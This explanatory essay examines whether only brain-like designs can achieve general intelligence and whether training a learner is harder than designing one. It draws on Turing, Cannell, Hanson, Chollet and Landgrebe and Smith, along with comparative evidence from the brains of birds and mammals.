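# Is the human brain the only workable design for general intelligence, and is teaching a learner harder than designing one?

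## What is being claimed, and who claims it?

General intelligence is the ability to learn and perform well across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Human beings are the usual example. Researchers have tried to produce the same ability in machines since the middle of the twentieth century, and people who write about that effort often make two claims together. The brain-only claim is that only a brain, or a system organised like one, can feasibly be generally intelligent. The education claim is that training such an intelligence is harder than designing it. The first claim can lead to the second, because anyone who thinks evolution has already produced the one workable design will expect most of the remaining difficulty to be in training. But a person can hold either claim without the other, and mostly different evidence bears on each.

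### The parts of a learner

In a program that learns to read handwritten digits from scanned pictures, the architecture is the fixed plan of the program's parts, how they connect and how information passes between them. It might be three layers of simple units, each passing numbers to the next. The learning algorithm is the rule by which experience changes the program. For example, after each wrong guess, the program might slightly adjust the strength of every connection in the direction that would have reduced the error. Training is everything the program receives once its builders have fixed the design, here thousands of pictures with the right answers attached. A prior is whatever a learner brings to a task before any experience. If the builders arrange the units so that a 7 in the corner of the picture counts the same as a 7 in the middle, the program never has to learn that from examples.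 A newborn's reflex of gripping a finger laid in its palm is also a prior.

The design includes both the architecture and the learning algorithm, but it helps to distinguish them, because someone can think that the architecture hardly matters and still think that the right learning algorithm is missing.

The words "wide range" in the definition also need a limit. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, treats general intelligence as a matter of degree, over a stated scope of tasks. He compares it with physical fitness: human bodies evolved for the savanna and can also climb Everest or play basketball, but they are useless on Venus. Human minds have similar limits. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the crudest rules a programmer could write. More generally,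 by the "no free lunch" theorem, any two optimisation methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem, so no learner is general in an absolute sense. The working definition requires only roughly the range that people manage.

### Turing's child machine

The idea of educating a machine instead of programming it goes back to the British mathematician Alan Turing, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Turing wanted a digital computer that could hold a typed conversation so well that a judge could not tell it from a person. He was not very worried about the hardware. He guessed that a billion binary digits of storage would be enough, about half of what he reckoned the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* held, and he noted that the parts of existing machines already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. The program still had to be written, and Turing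 produced about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people working every day for fifty years would produce about 1.1 billion digits (60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50). Turing thought such a team might finish the job if none of its work was discarded, but he considered a quicker method desirable.

To avoid programming an adult mind directly, Turing asked how such a mind comes to be the way it is. He listed its state at birth, its education, and other experience that nobody would call education. A programmer who writes the adult mind directly has to supply the product of all three by hand. Turing proposed writing only the starting state, a program that simulates a child's mind, and then teaching it. The plan depends on the child's program being short. Turing compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and acknowledged that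 this was a presumption and a hope. He assumed, as a first approximation, that teaching the program would take about as much work as teaching a human child, which would be far less than three thousand worker-years of programming.

Turing himself pointed out that nobody should expect to find a good child machine at the first attempt. The experimenter has to build one, teach it, see how well it learns, then try another and compare. Turing likened this to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material and the experimenter's judgement as natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who traces a weakness to its cause can think of a remedy instead of waiting for a lucky mutation. Still, each candidate needs some teaching before anyone can judge it. If building one candidate takes effort *d*, teaching it far enough to judge takes *t*,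 and the search takes *n* candidates, the total effort is roughly *n*(*d* + *t*). Turing made an assumption about the effort of teaching but none about *n*. If *n* is large, finding the design is the hard part, even though most of the effort goes into teaching.

Turing also thought that teaching had to be more than reward and punishment. A pupil who receives nothing else from the teacher cannot take in more information than the number of rewards and punishments applied. A child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times. So the machine needs some channel for language as well. Turing left open how much to build in beforehand. The experimenter might keep the child machine as simple as possible or give it a complete system of logic from the start.

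Turing's own trials did not get far. Proudfoot's *Child machines* recounts that he had to use "paper machines", people who followed a set of rules with pencil and rubber. The one design he tried to train with "pain" and "pleasure" signals learned so slowly that he was disappointed. So in 1950 the idea of educating a machine was supported by good arithmetic but hardly any results.

Turing did not claim that the human brain is the only workable design for general intelligence. Proudfoot notes that some of his designs were simplified nervous systems, but he held that any digital computer with enough storage and speed can imitate any other, given the right program. He considered the use of electricity by both brains and computers a superficial similarity. He used the human child as a model for the order of work, which was to build a learner first and then teach it.

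### Three strengths of the brain-only claim

One version of the claim is that only living brain tissue, or something very close to it, can produce general intelligence. The technology writer Kevin Kelly comes closest to this view in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), on his site The Technium, but he restricts it to human-like thought, which he says needs "very human-like wet tissue". He also expects big, complex minds in silicon, though not human-like ones, and denies that people have general-purpose minds, so his essay gives the claim only limited support.

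Another version of the claim allows any material, as long as the parts and the learning are organised as they are in a brain. In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, Jacob Cannell (2015) argues that a successful artificial intelligence will probably, but not necessarily, resemble the brain in this way. He considers the brain a universal learning machine, meaning a system with little built in except a general learning mechanism and a reward system.

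This version is ambiguous because "like a brain" can describe a loose resemblance or a close one. Scott Alexander, in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, expects a general AI to use neural networks (webs of simple connected units that learn by adjusting their connections) because the brain is itself a neural network. By that standard, the large language models behind today's chatbots are already brain-like, and the claim rules out very little that anyone is building. It rules out nearly everything if "like a brain" means having a counterpart to each major brain structure, wired together in the same loops. Anyone defending the claim has to choose how close the resemblance must be before looking at the results.

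The narrowest version of the claim is that general intelligence requires a copy of a human brain, which engineers would scan and run as software. The economist Robin Hanson thinks such emulations will probably arrive before hand-written AI, but he accepts that both routes are feasible. The versions do not fall on a single scale, because a working emulation on silicon chips would meet the copy version's requirement but refute the version that requires biological tissue.

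### The education claim, and Hanson's case for content

The education claim also has an ambiguous word, "hard". Cannell writes that in the end data "is all that matters", and concludes that builders should think about how to educate minds. But data can matter a great deal and still be easy to get. Text may supply nearly all of what a language model learns and still be the cheap part of the project, because other people have already written it. To show that training is the hard part, someone has to show that it takes more effort, money or unsolved research than the design does.

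Hanson makes the fullest argument for playing down design. He debated the future of AI with Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on a shared blog in 2008 and in person in 2011. They disagreed about whether one AI project could leap past the rest of the world within weeks. Hanson thought the answer depended on how many big insights into the architecture of thinking remain undiscovered, and he expected very few. Innovation researchers have found that most value comes from many small improvements, and older AI researchers commonly said that new architectures were nearly always rearrangements of old ones. Most AI successes, he thought, came when hardware grew cheap enough to run old methods harder. He also cited Doug Lenat, whose program EURISKO Yudkowsky admired for its architecture. But Lenat himself concluded from EURISKO that the main obstacle is how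 little the program knows, since the more one knows, the faster one can learn.

Yudkowsky's hardest evidence for Hanson to explain was the gap between chimpanzees and humans. Chimps cannot function as scientists in human society, and humans have completely outstripped them, which looks like the result of a better design. Hanson replied that the human advantage was culture, which brings only minor benefits until it has enough support and then brings large ones, so no great architectural difference is necessary. In AI Impacts' later interview notes, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he attributes language and cultural evolution to several modest improvements in the brain. This is a decent answer to the claim that humans have some special architecture, but it weakens the argument for education, because those improvements were in the learner, and on Hanson's own account culture brought little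 without enough support. A small difference in design can be indispensable and may still be hard to find.

Hanson's position also only partly matches the case for education. He credits future superintelligence to "vast mental content and computational resources", and computing power is neither design nor teaching. The content need not come from teaching either. Lenat's later project, Cyc, was a huge store of common-sense knowledge that people coded by hand, and Hanson conceded in 2011 that Cyc still did not learn fast. According to notes from AI Impacts, he locates intelligence in many tools that are not fully general. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later look back at the debate, takes Hanson's model to imply that deep learning (training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data) could not work, because each skill would need its own custom engineering. Cannell,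 however, quotes Hanson's conclusion with approval and thinks that deep learning supports it.

Part of the confusion is over whether hand-entered knowledge counts as teaching or design. The facts that Lenat's staff entered into Cyc could be classified as either. Turing was not troubled by this ambiguity, since from his point of view mechanism and writing were "almost synonymous". But it matters when comparing the difficulty of design and teaching, because the classification changes how much work is attributed to each.

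Steven Byrnes writes in *Foom & Doom 1* that he does not expect large language models to scale to superintelligence. He expects it to come from a very different, brain-like kind of AI, whose learning algorithm nobody has yet discovered, so for him the obstacle is design. His view of the brain, like Cannell's, is a judgement about what is likely, so both fit only loosely in the table's upper row.

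| | Training or content is the main thing | Design is the main thing, or no claim about training |
|---|---|---|
| **Needs a brain or something like one** | Cannell: brain-like design probable, data decisive | Kelly: brain-like tissue, for human-like thought only; Byrnes: a brain-like algorithm, still undiscovered |
| **Other designs can work** | Hanson: content and computing power, with architecture a minor addition | Yudkowsky: hand-written AI more likely than emulation to come first, with big architectural insights still to find |

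Someone holds each position. Cannell and Byrnes illustrate this best, since both look to the brain but disagree about what is missing.

### Why a high score cannot settle it

Chollet argues that a machine's skill at a game doesn't show whether its designers or its teachers deserve the credit, because a developer can produce skill in two ways. The developer can write the solution into the program, as IBM's engineers did with the chess computer Deep Blue, or give the program a huge amount of practice. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players, but once the public could play against it, non-champions found reliable ways to win within days. In the extreme case, a lookup table would be enough. Given unlimited recorded play, it could store a good action for every kind of situation and, when a new one comes up, use the action stored for the nearest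 match. Such a table could master any video game but would have almost no ability to cope with anything else.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a learner acquires skill across some range of tasks, given its priors, its experience and how much the tasks differ from what it has met before. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get a similar amount of practice on tasks they didn't know about in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent. Roughly, a test score depends on at least two unknowns, the learner's design and its training. To separate their effects, an experimenter has to hold one fixed and vary the other.

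If intelligence is the rate at which a learner turns experience into skill, then ordinary lessons supply skill rather than intelligence, and only lessons that make someone a better learner would increase intelligence. Chollet's definition therefore makes the education claim close to false by definition, which is too quick a way to settle it. He calls his definition one useful definition among many. The working definition used at the start, to learn *and* perform well, leaves the question open. On Turing's notebook, Chollet thinks that the human mind is neither a blank slate nor a bundle of special-purpose programs, and he would build basic knowledge of objects, agents, numbers and space into a machine from the start.

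### What would count as evidence

A single generally intelligent machine in silicon would refute the tissue version of the brain-only claim as a claim about general intelligence. Kelly's narrower version would survive, because he could reply that the machine does not think the way people do, and without an agreed measure of likeness nobody could show him wrong. Any general intelligence that is not a human brain or an emulation of one would refute the copy version. The claim that general intelligence needs brain-like organisation is harder to test. Evidence against it would be a system that learns and performs across unfamiliar tasks while lacking some feature of the brain that defenders had named beforehand as essential. Animals with very differently built nervous systems can supply some of this evidence, and so can current AI. Evidence for it would be a record of other designs stalling at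 the same point however much data and computing power they got, or of successful designs coming to resemble the brain without anyone intending it. A record of failure would be weak support, though, because it covers only the designs that people thought to try.

If the education claim is right, changing the training should matter more than changing the design. Children who miss out on upbringing or schooling should fall far short of what the same brains normally achieve, and different architectures should perform about equally well when given the same data and computing power. The claim would be weaker if learners given the same training ended up with very different abilities, or if a new learning algorithm matched older ones with a thousandth of the experience. Such results would support Byrnes's view. Even if the claim's predictions clearly held, that would show only that training makes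 a large difference. Whether training is also harder to get right than design depends on how much work the training took and how many designs failed before one could benefit from it.

Cannell argues that finding things people cannot learn in practice does not refute the view of the brain as a universal learner, because they might have too little time or too little hardware. That is fair in a single case, but as a general policy it would mean that no failure to learn could count against the view. The useful tests are therefore those in which the experimenter says in advance how much experience should be enough.

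## Why might only a brain be able to do it?

People argue for the brain-only claim from different starting points and reach different versions of it. Cannell starts from the energy cost of computing and concludes that practical AI will be organised like a brain. Kelly starts from the theory of computation and concludes that living tissue is needed. The mathematician Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith conclude from the mathematics of complex systems that no machine will ever have general intelligence, which would rule out Cannell's brain-like machines too. A theorem about learning also implies, on one reading, that there is no general intelligence to build.

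### The efficient brain

In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell argues that the brain gets about as much computation out of its energy as any conventional computer could. Cannell also argues that physics and economics push every builder towards efficient designs, and that efficient designs turn out alike. Cannell concludes that a practical general AI will be roughly brain-like, and adds that it will need something like an upbringing.

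The case for the first premise starts with the energy the brain uses per synaptic event. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses (the junctions where one nerve cell acts on another), each active about once a second, and it runs on about 10 watts, so each event uses about 10⁻¹³ joules. The Landauer limit is the minimum heat a computer must give off when it erases one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A synaptic event therefore uses about thirty million times that minimum.

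Cannell thinks that erasing a bit is the wrong comparison. A synapse does something closer to multiplying two numbers, and signals also have to travel. By his calculation, pushing one bit along a wire costs around 10⁻¹³ joules per millimetre in chips and brains alike, and a typical connection in the brain is about a millimetre long. So the brain pays roughly what its wiring demands. (When he works from the total length of the wiring instead, he gets about 1 watt out of the 10, which still leaves only a factor of ten to save.)

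A reply, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, objects that these are limits of engineering rather than physics. Physics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. Physics also doesn't require multiplication to use the brain's noisy analogue method, for which Cannell allows about 6,000 electronvolts. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally could in principle take less than 0.32 electronvolts. In the discussion afterwards, Cannell agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation", meaning the kind of computer that people know how to build. Two researchers had already doubted the stronger claim that the brain is near the limits set by physics. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert expected the machinery that carries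 a bit along a nerve fibre to be very far from the theoretical limits. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation comes anywhere near Landauer's limit. Cannell's narrower claim is still substantial, because nobody yet sells an unconventional computer that could avoid these limits.

Even if the brain is the best possible machine at 10 watts, a far less efficient design could still be practical. If another design used a thousand times as much power as the brain, each mind would need 10 kilowatts, and a 10-megawatt data centre could run a thousand of them. Cannell himself estimates that anyone who knew the brain's remaining secrets could run brain-sized agents on existing graphics chips for a kilowatt each or less, and that the world could afford billions of them. At ten US cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity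 for an agent drawing a full kilowatt, a hundred times the brain's power, would cost ten cents an hour.

The best design also depends on the constraints. Cannell attributes the brain's slowness to heat. The same circuit running a thousand times faster would give off about 10 kilowatts, and a million times faster about 10 megawatts. That much heat would be fatal inside a skull, but a building can be cooled at a cost. A builder who can use more energy to gain speed may well find that a different design is best.

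Cannell's evidence that designs converge is the success of deep learning, which he counts as reverse engineering of the brain. But this uses "brain-like" in the loose sense. In his earlier *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, he called universal learning perhaps the only viable path to general AI, but many machines could be universal learners without resembling a brain inside, just as I-beams and bones both carry loads efficiently with different structures. His argument is a reasonable forecast for a world that runs billions of minds and is short of energy, because builders there would have good reason to copy the brain's energy-saving features. It gives little reason to think that the first general AI must be brain-like in any closer sense.

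### Kelly's wet tissue

Kelly accepts Turing's point that one computer can imitate any other, but only if it has unlimited memory and time. He argues that no real computer has either. Thinking in the real world has time limits, so two very different machines that carry out the same process will not be equivalent in real time. He concludes that equivalent thinking needs equivalent material, which for human thinking means wet tissue.

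The premise is true, and Kelly is right that time and memory matter, but the conclusion depends on how much of each an imitation needs. An imitation that runs at a different speed fails only if it is too slow for the job. Nerve cells fire at most about a thousand times a second, while chips switch about a billion times a second. By Cannell's estimate, a single graphics chip from 2021 could do the arithmetic of a brain-sized network at the brain's speed, but it has less than a thousandth of the memory, so the job would take about a thousand chips. That estimate could be much too low if nerve cells do far more than pass weighted signals to each other. Kelly's argument would then be somewhat stronger, but it would still depend on measurement rather than principle.

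The conclusion covers only human-like thought. A machine might have a sense of humour that no human shares and still learn chemistry, carpentry and Portuguese. Kelly compares this to flight. Inventors took the idea from flapping wings but built successful aeroplanes with fixed wings and propellers. He expects the alienness of machine minds to be their chief asset. He also doubts that artificial wet brains would be worth the money, because people can already make a human in nine months, and that becomes the more sensible choice as the tissue gets closer to a human brain.

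### Must a builder model the mind?

In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), Landgrebe and Smith argue that general AI is impossible because it would have to emulate human conversation. They claim that there can be no mathematical model of how people behave in conversation, and so no program that implements one. Their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (second edition, 2025) extends the argument to the whole mind, which they hold is a complex system that keeps evolving, depends on its context and never settles into a fixed set of possible states. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they allow that a machine can partially emulate such a system, as a forecast emulates the weather. They are strict materialists, so their argument does not rely on the existence of a soul.

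Their latest version, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), relies on a property called ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at all the possible cases at once. Their example of a process that lacks it is a gamble in which the average is a poor guide to what will happen to any one player. Each coin flip multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6. Averaged over all players, wealth grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. But a player who wins exactly half the time loses 10% every two rounds, because 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. After a hundred rounds this player has about half a percent of the original stake left, while a few lucky players have raised the average to more than 130 times the stake.

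Landgrebe and Smith apply the point to machine learning. A program learns by reducing its average error on past examples, and it is mathematically guaranteed to do equally well on future cases only if those cases come from the same distribution. They argue that in human life the distribution never stays the same.

Landgrebe and Smith are right about the guarantee. But people live in the same shifting world without one, and Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain responds adequately to such processes with no preparation. So at least one physical system copes without anyone having a mathematical model of its surroundings. They argue that a machine could not do the same, because a computer can only execute a model and nobody can obtain an adequate model of a brain. Simulating a brain from basic physics would require the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles. This is a serious objection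 to copying a brain particle by particle, though anyone planning an emulation would hope to copy cells instead.

This is an objection to building intelligence only if copying the brain is the only route. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, finds this assumption in Landgrebe and Smith's book, which calls a software emulation of the human neurocognitive system the "only way". Rapaport distinguishes emulation, which reproduces the inner steps, from simulation, which only has to produce the same results. Most AI researchers want the results. The builders of learning machines write a learning rule and leave the rest to training, as Turing proposed, rather than writing down a model of the finished mind. Landgrebe and Smith reply that a trained network is still a model fitted to past data, which brings the argument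 back to the missing guarantee.

Rapaport also notices that the book sometimes uses "cannot" to mean that no known mathematics can model complex systems, and sometimes to mean that no possible mathematics could. The conclusion requires the second meaning, but the evidence supports only the first. Mathematicians can prove that some things are impossible. Turing, for example, showed that no program can work out, for every program, whether it will ever stop, because assuming that such a program exists leads to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith offer no such proof. They argue that the necessary revolution in mathematics would have to go further than the invention of calculus, and they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled it out.

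Landgrebe and Smith also set a very high standard. They think self-driving cars need the reliability of a mathematical proof, whereas Rapaport would be satisfied with fewer serious accidents than human drivers have. Fjelland (2024), in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence*, agrees with Landgrebe and Smith and repeats their example of the pause in a conversation, whose proper length differs between a memorial dinner and a cocktail party. The example shows how much people take in at once, but people judge pauses without equations, and often badly. Landgrebe and Smith now predict that machines will fail on material unlike anything in their training, which is an ordinary forecast that anyone can test with new problems.

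### No free lunch

In a 2017 essay arguing against an intelligence explosion, Chollet used the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that no intelligence is general. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gives a precise version of the theorem, which Wolpert proved in 1996. Averaged over all possible yes-or-no classification problems, every learner gets exactly 50% of the unseen cases right.

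Suppose a learner has seen a hundred mushrooms, each labelled safe or poisonous, and has to judge the next one. For every possible world in which that mushroom is poisonous, there is an otherwise identical one in which it is safe. If all these worlds are equally likely, any guess the learner makes is right in half of them, no matter how clever it is.

Chollet concluded that every intelligence is specialised, and that human intelligence is specialised in being human just as an octopus's is in being an octopus. Someone could extend his argument, though he did not, to say that if "general" intelligence is really a human speciality, perhaps only the assumptions built into a human brain can produce it.

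Yudkowsky's answer, in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by his institute, is that our world is not a random draw from all possible worlds. Nearly all of those are noise, and ours has patterns. He illustrates this with ways of predicting a coin that may be biased:

- One predictor always gives heads a 73% chance. It is perfect for a coin with exactly that bias and bad for most others.
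- Laplace's rule, an old formula in probability, starts with no opinion about the bias. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives heads a probability of (*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2). After four heads and no tails, that is 5/6. Within a couple of hundred flips it does about as well as the first predictor on the 73% coin, and it can also learn a 7% coin.
- A person can do all this roughly and also notice that heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails is a repeating pattern. Laplace's rule would only settle on one third heads.

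Under the theorem, all three predictors do equally well, because none of them beats guessing in a world of pure noise. But someone who took every sequence of coin flips to be equally likely would still expect tails half the time after a thousand heads in a row. In a world with patterns, each predictor on the list copes with more situations than the one before, so it is more general in a reasonable sense. Yudkowsky adds that people can walk on the Moon, which evolution never prepared them for, because induction works there too.

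Goldblum and colleagues back this up with measurements, taking the complexity of data to be the length of the shortest program that produces it. Fewer than one random string in five hundred can be shortened by even ten bits, but real datasets compress well. The researchers then took networks designed for recognising images and trained them on tables of airline delays and advertising clicks, rearranged as pictures with no meaningful layout. The networks still learned, and the researchers proved limits on their error that were better than chance. Even language models with random, untrained connections were more likely to produce simple sequences than complicated ones. A flexible learner that favours simplicity can therefore handle many unrelated problems, and it doesn't have to be a brain to favour simplicity.

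*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that people adapt well only within the range of tasks that evolution prepared them for. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, is bad at chess compared with programs that are not hard to write. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, a co-author of the paper, had already made the point on a podcast. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but argued that a brain could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

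Kelly's objection applies to that defence, because nobody has unlimited time or memory, and Goldfeder and colleagues make much the same reply. Hassabis made a better point, which is that people who evolved to hunt and gather invented chess, science and the 747. Their range is limited, but it goes far beyond anything evolution selected for. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes, based on the theorem, that any claim of general learning presupposes some distribution of tasks. The working definition already accepts that limit. The chess example weakens the brain-only claim more than it supports it, because a machine with quite different assumptions beat the brain at something people care about.

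### The brain as a guide

Many researchers who reject the brain-only claim still think the brain is the best place to look for ideas. George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli (2020), in *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense*, argue this from the same theorem. The more a learner assumes, the faster it learns and the fewer problems it can solve. A builder therefore needs assumptions specific enough for learning to finish in a reasonable time and broad enough to cover most of what people do. The brain is proof that such a set of assumptions exists, so studying the brain should shorten the search.

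Not everything in a brain is worth copying, though. George and colleagues warn that some of its features may only reflect the material it is made of or a shortage of hardware. They therefore look for three things together: a feature of the brain, a regularity in the world that it matches, and a computational reason why it helps. For instance, the visual cortex handles outlines and surfaces in separate, interacting streams. This matches the world, where an object's shape can stay the same while its colour or texture changes. A program that represents outlines and surfaces separately can recombine them instead of learning every combination from scratch. George and colleagues built this separation into their vision system, the Recursive Cortical Network.

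This is a sensible research strategy, but the brain shows only that one good set of assumptions exists, and there may be many others. George and colleagues also credit the flexible intelligence of mammals to the neocortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, although some clever birds have nothing laid out like it. Their complaint that AI needs separate data and training for each task is now outdated. Goldblum and colleagues point out that the transformer, a single neural-network architecture, now handles jobs that each used to need a specialised system. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) accepts that all learning needs some built-in bias, but notes that practical methods based on specialised assumptions have not scaled well. A builder who copies too many details from the brain could have the same problem.

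*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) also doubts that more data and computing power will be enough. It argues that human-type general intelligence "is not a property of computational architecture alone", and that its requirements lie at several levels of description, none of which reduces to another. But it also holds that the same kind of thing at a higher level can be made in many ways at the level below. If so, a builder would have to meet all the requirements that the brain meets, but could use different parts.

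## Have brains built on other plans become intelligent?

Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor about 320 million years ago, and their forebrains now look very different. If some birds learn and solve problems about as well as apes, then that level of intelligence doesn't require the layout of a human brain, though a higher level might.

### Sheets and clusters

The pallium is the upper part of the forebrain in every vertebrate. In mammals, much of it is neocortex, a sheet of nerve cells in six layers. Signals from the senses pass through the thalamus, deeper in the brain, to cells in the fourth layer. Cells in the second and third layers combine them with other signals, and cells in the deepest layers send the result to the rest of the brain. A bird's pallium consists of clusters of cells, called nuclei, instead of such a sheet. According to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at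 Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals*, neuroanatomists in the early twentieth century concluded from this difference that birds were not very smart and acted largely on reflex.

In the 1960s the neuroanatomist Harvey Karten traced the connections in the brains of pigeons and other birds and found that the clusters are wired together much like the layers of the cortex. The similarity is clearest in the dorsal ventricular ridge, a mass of clusters that makes up much of the bird pallium. One cluster receives signals from the thalamus, another combines them, and a third sends the output elsewhere.

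Bird brains are also much smaller. Onur Güntürkün, who studies brain structure at Ruhr University Bochum, told Quanta Magazine that a bird with a 10-gram brain does "pretty much the same" as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram one. Densely packed neurons explain part of this. *Bird brains* (2016) reports that songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of similar size, and a larger share of them in the forebrain. But at that density a 10-gram bird brain has only about as many neurons as the 20-gram brain of a small monkey, so if crows do match chimpanzees, they do it with far fewer neurons.

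### What crows, jays and ravens did

*Large-scale network organization in the avian forebrain* (2013) lists tool making and planning among the abilities reported in the crow family. In the best-known tool experiment, Alex Weir, Jackie Chappell and Alex Kacelnik (2002) put a small bucket of food at the bottom of a vertical tube and gave two captive New Caledonian crows a straight piece of wire. One of them, Betty, bent the wire into a hook and lifted the bucket out in nine of ten valid trials, without training in bending wire. Other researchers later found that wild-caught crows of her species bend plant stems when making tools, so Betty may have been applying an existing habit to a new material.

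Caroline Raby and colleagues (2007) tested planning in western scrub jays, which store food. Each jay spent alternate mornings in a room where it got breakfast and a room where it got none. One evening the researchers unexpectedly gave the jays nuts that they could store in either room. The jays put about three times as many in the room without breakfast. Pendleton and Clayton (2026), in *Time in mind*, describe a similar "spoon test" of planning, in which a subject must use a past experience to prepare for a need that will arise somewhere else. A jay might pass such a test by imagining a hungry morning, or by following a simpler rule such as storing food where food has been scarce. Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, complain that results in this field often fit an impressive explanation without ruling out plausible alternatives.

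*Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) reports a broader comparison. The researchers adapted a set of tests designed for primates and gave it to eight hand-raised ravens between the ages of four and sixteen months. Even at four months, the ravens did about as well as adult chimpanzees and orangutans at judging quantities, understanding causes and learning from others. They did worse on spatial tasks, such as tracking food under cups that an experimenter moved.

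*Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity* (2017) raises a doubt about the evidence for general intelligence in birds. Researchers had mostly tested tool use in a species that makes tools in the wild, and memory for stored food in a species that stores it, so each result could reflect a separate specialised skill. Evidence that a bird does well on many kinds of task partly answers this doubt, but there is still no equivalent of an IQ test that works across species.

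### One circuit, built in two ways

Karten concluded in 1969 that birds and mammals had inherited their similar circuits from a common ancestor. A few decades later, the anatomist Luis Puelles compared embryos and found that the neocortex and the dorsal ventricular ridge grow from different parts of the embryonic pallium, so he thought the circuits had evolved separately. If Puelles was right, evolution produced such a circuit at least twice, whereas Karten's view makes birds and mammals two versions of one successful design.

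Two papers in *Science* in February 2025 support Puelles on this point. The first, *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, 2025), compared chicks, geckos and mice. The researchers injected a chemical that dividing cells build into their DNA. Cells born around the time of the injection keep this label, so the researchers could later see where those cells had settled and which genes they were using.

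Mice and chicks build their sensory circuits in different orders. In mice, the cells that send signals out of the cortex are born before those that receive signals from the thalamus, and the cells that combine signals come last. In the chick's dorsal ventricular ridge, the receiving cells come first, and the last-born cells don't join the circuit. Birds also have a second sensory circuit, in a region called the hyperpallium, where cells born at the same time end up in all three roles. Geckos seem to use the mammalian order in one circuit and the bird order in another, but the researchers had only two or three gecko embryos for each stage.

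The cells differ too. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues pooled early-born neurons from chicks and mice and used a program to group them by gene activity. Four of the six groups of excitatory neurons, which pass signals on, each came almost entirely from one species, but this was true of none of the four groups of inhibitory neurons, which damp signals.

The second paper, *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues, 2025), found the same contrast across the whole chicken pallium. The researchers measured gene activity in about 92,000 cells from adult chickens, plus more from embryos, and compared them with cells from mice, lizards and turtles. Nearly all the chicken's inhibitory neuron types had a clear match in mice. Excitatory neurons matched well in the hippocampus, which is important for memory, but had mostly diverged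 elsewhere.

Zaremba and colleagues also found that two regions of the chicken brain become more alike as they mature. The hyperpallium and the nidopallium, the largest part of the dorsal ventricular ridge, start in different parts of the embryo and still consist mostly of different cell types shortly before hatching. In adults they share several types of neuron, so alike that the researchers found no significant difference in which stretches of DNA were accessible. If cells with different origins can become this similar within one bird, then similar adult circuits in birds and mammals are weak evidence of common descent.

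The dispute isn't quite over. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues assume that an inherited circuit would still develop in the inherited way. They acknowledge that natural selection might have preserved an ancient circuit while the way embryos build it changed, but they consider separate evolution the simpler explanation. Maria Tosches, who studies brain development at Columbia University, told Quanta Magazine that Puelles was right, while Güntürkün thought the results fitted Karten's ideas better. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* (2026) still treats as open the question of which pallial regions correspond across vertebrates. The two *Science* papers also studied chickens rather than crows, and the first looked only at sensory circuits, so they explain more about how birds build a pallium than about why some birds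 are clever.

### Many designs or few?

Fernando García-Moreno, a senior author on both papers, says in Ikerbasque's *Birds have developed complex brains independently of mammals* that evolution "has found multiple solutions to building complex brains". Tosches draws nearly the opposite conclusion, telling Quanta Magazine that there are "limited degrees of freedom" for making an intelligent brain, at least among vertebrates.

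Other evidence supports her view. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* (2022) describes a part of the bird pallium that works much like the mammalian prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning and self-control. *NSF Workshop Report* (Gogola, Joyce and colleagues, 2025) points to similarities between crows and primates in the circuits and molecules behind working memory. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* (2018) reports that parrots, unlike other birds, have a greatly enlarged midbrain nucleus on a route between the forebrain and the cerebellum.

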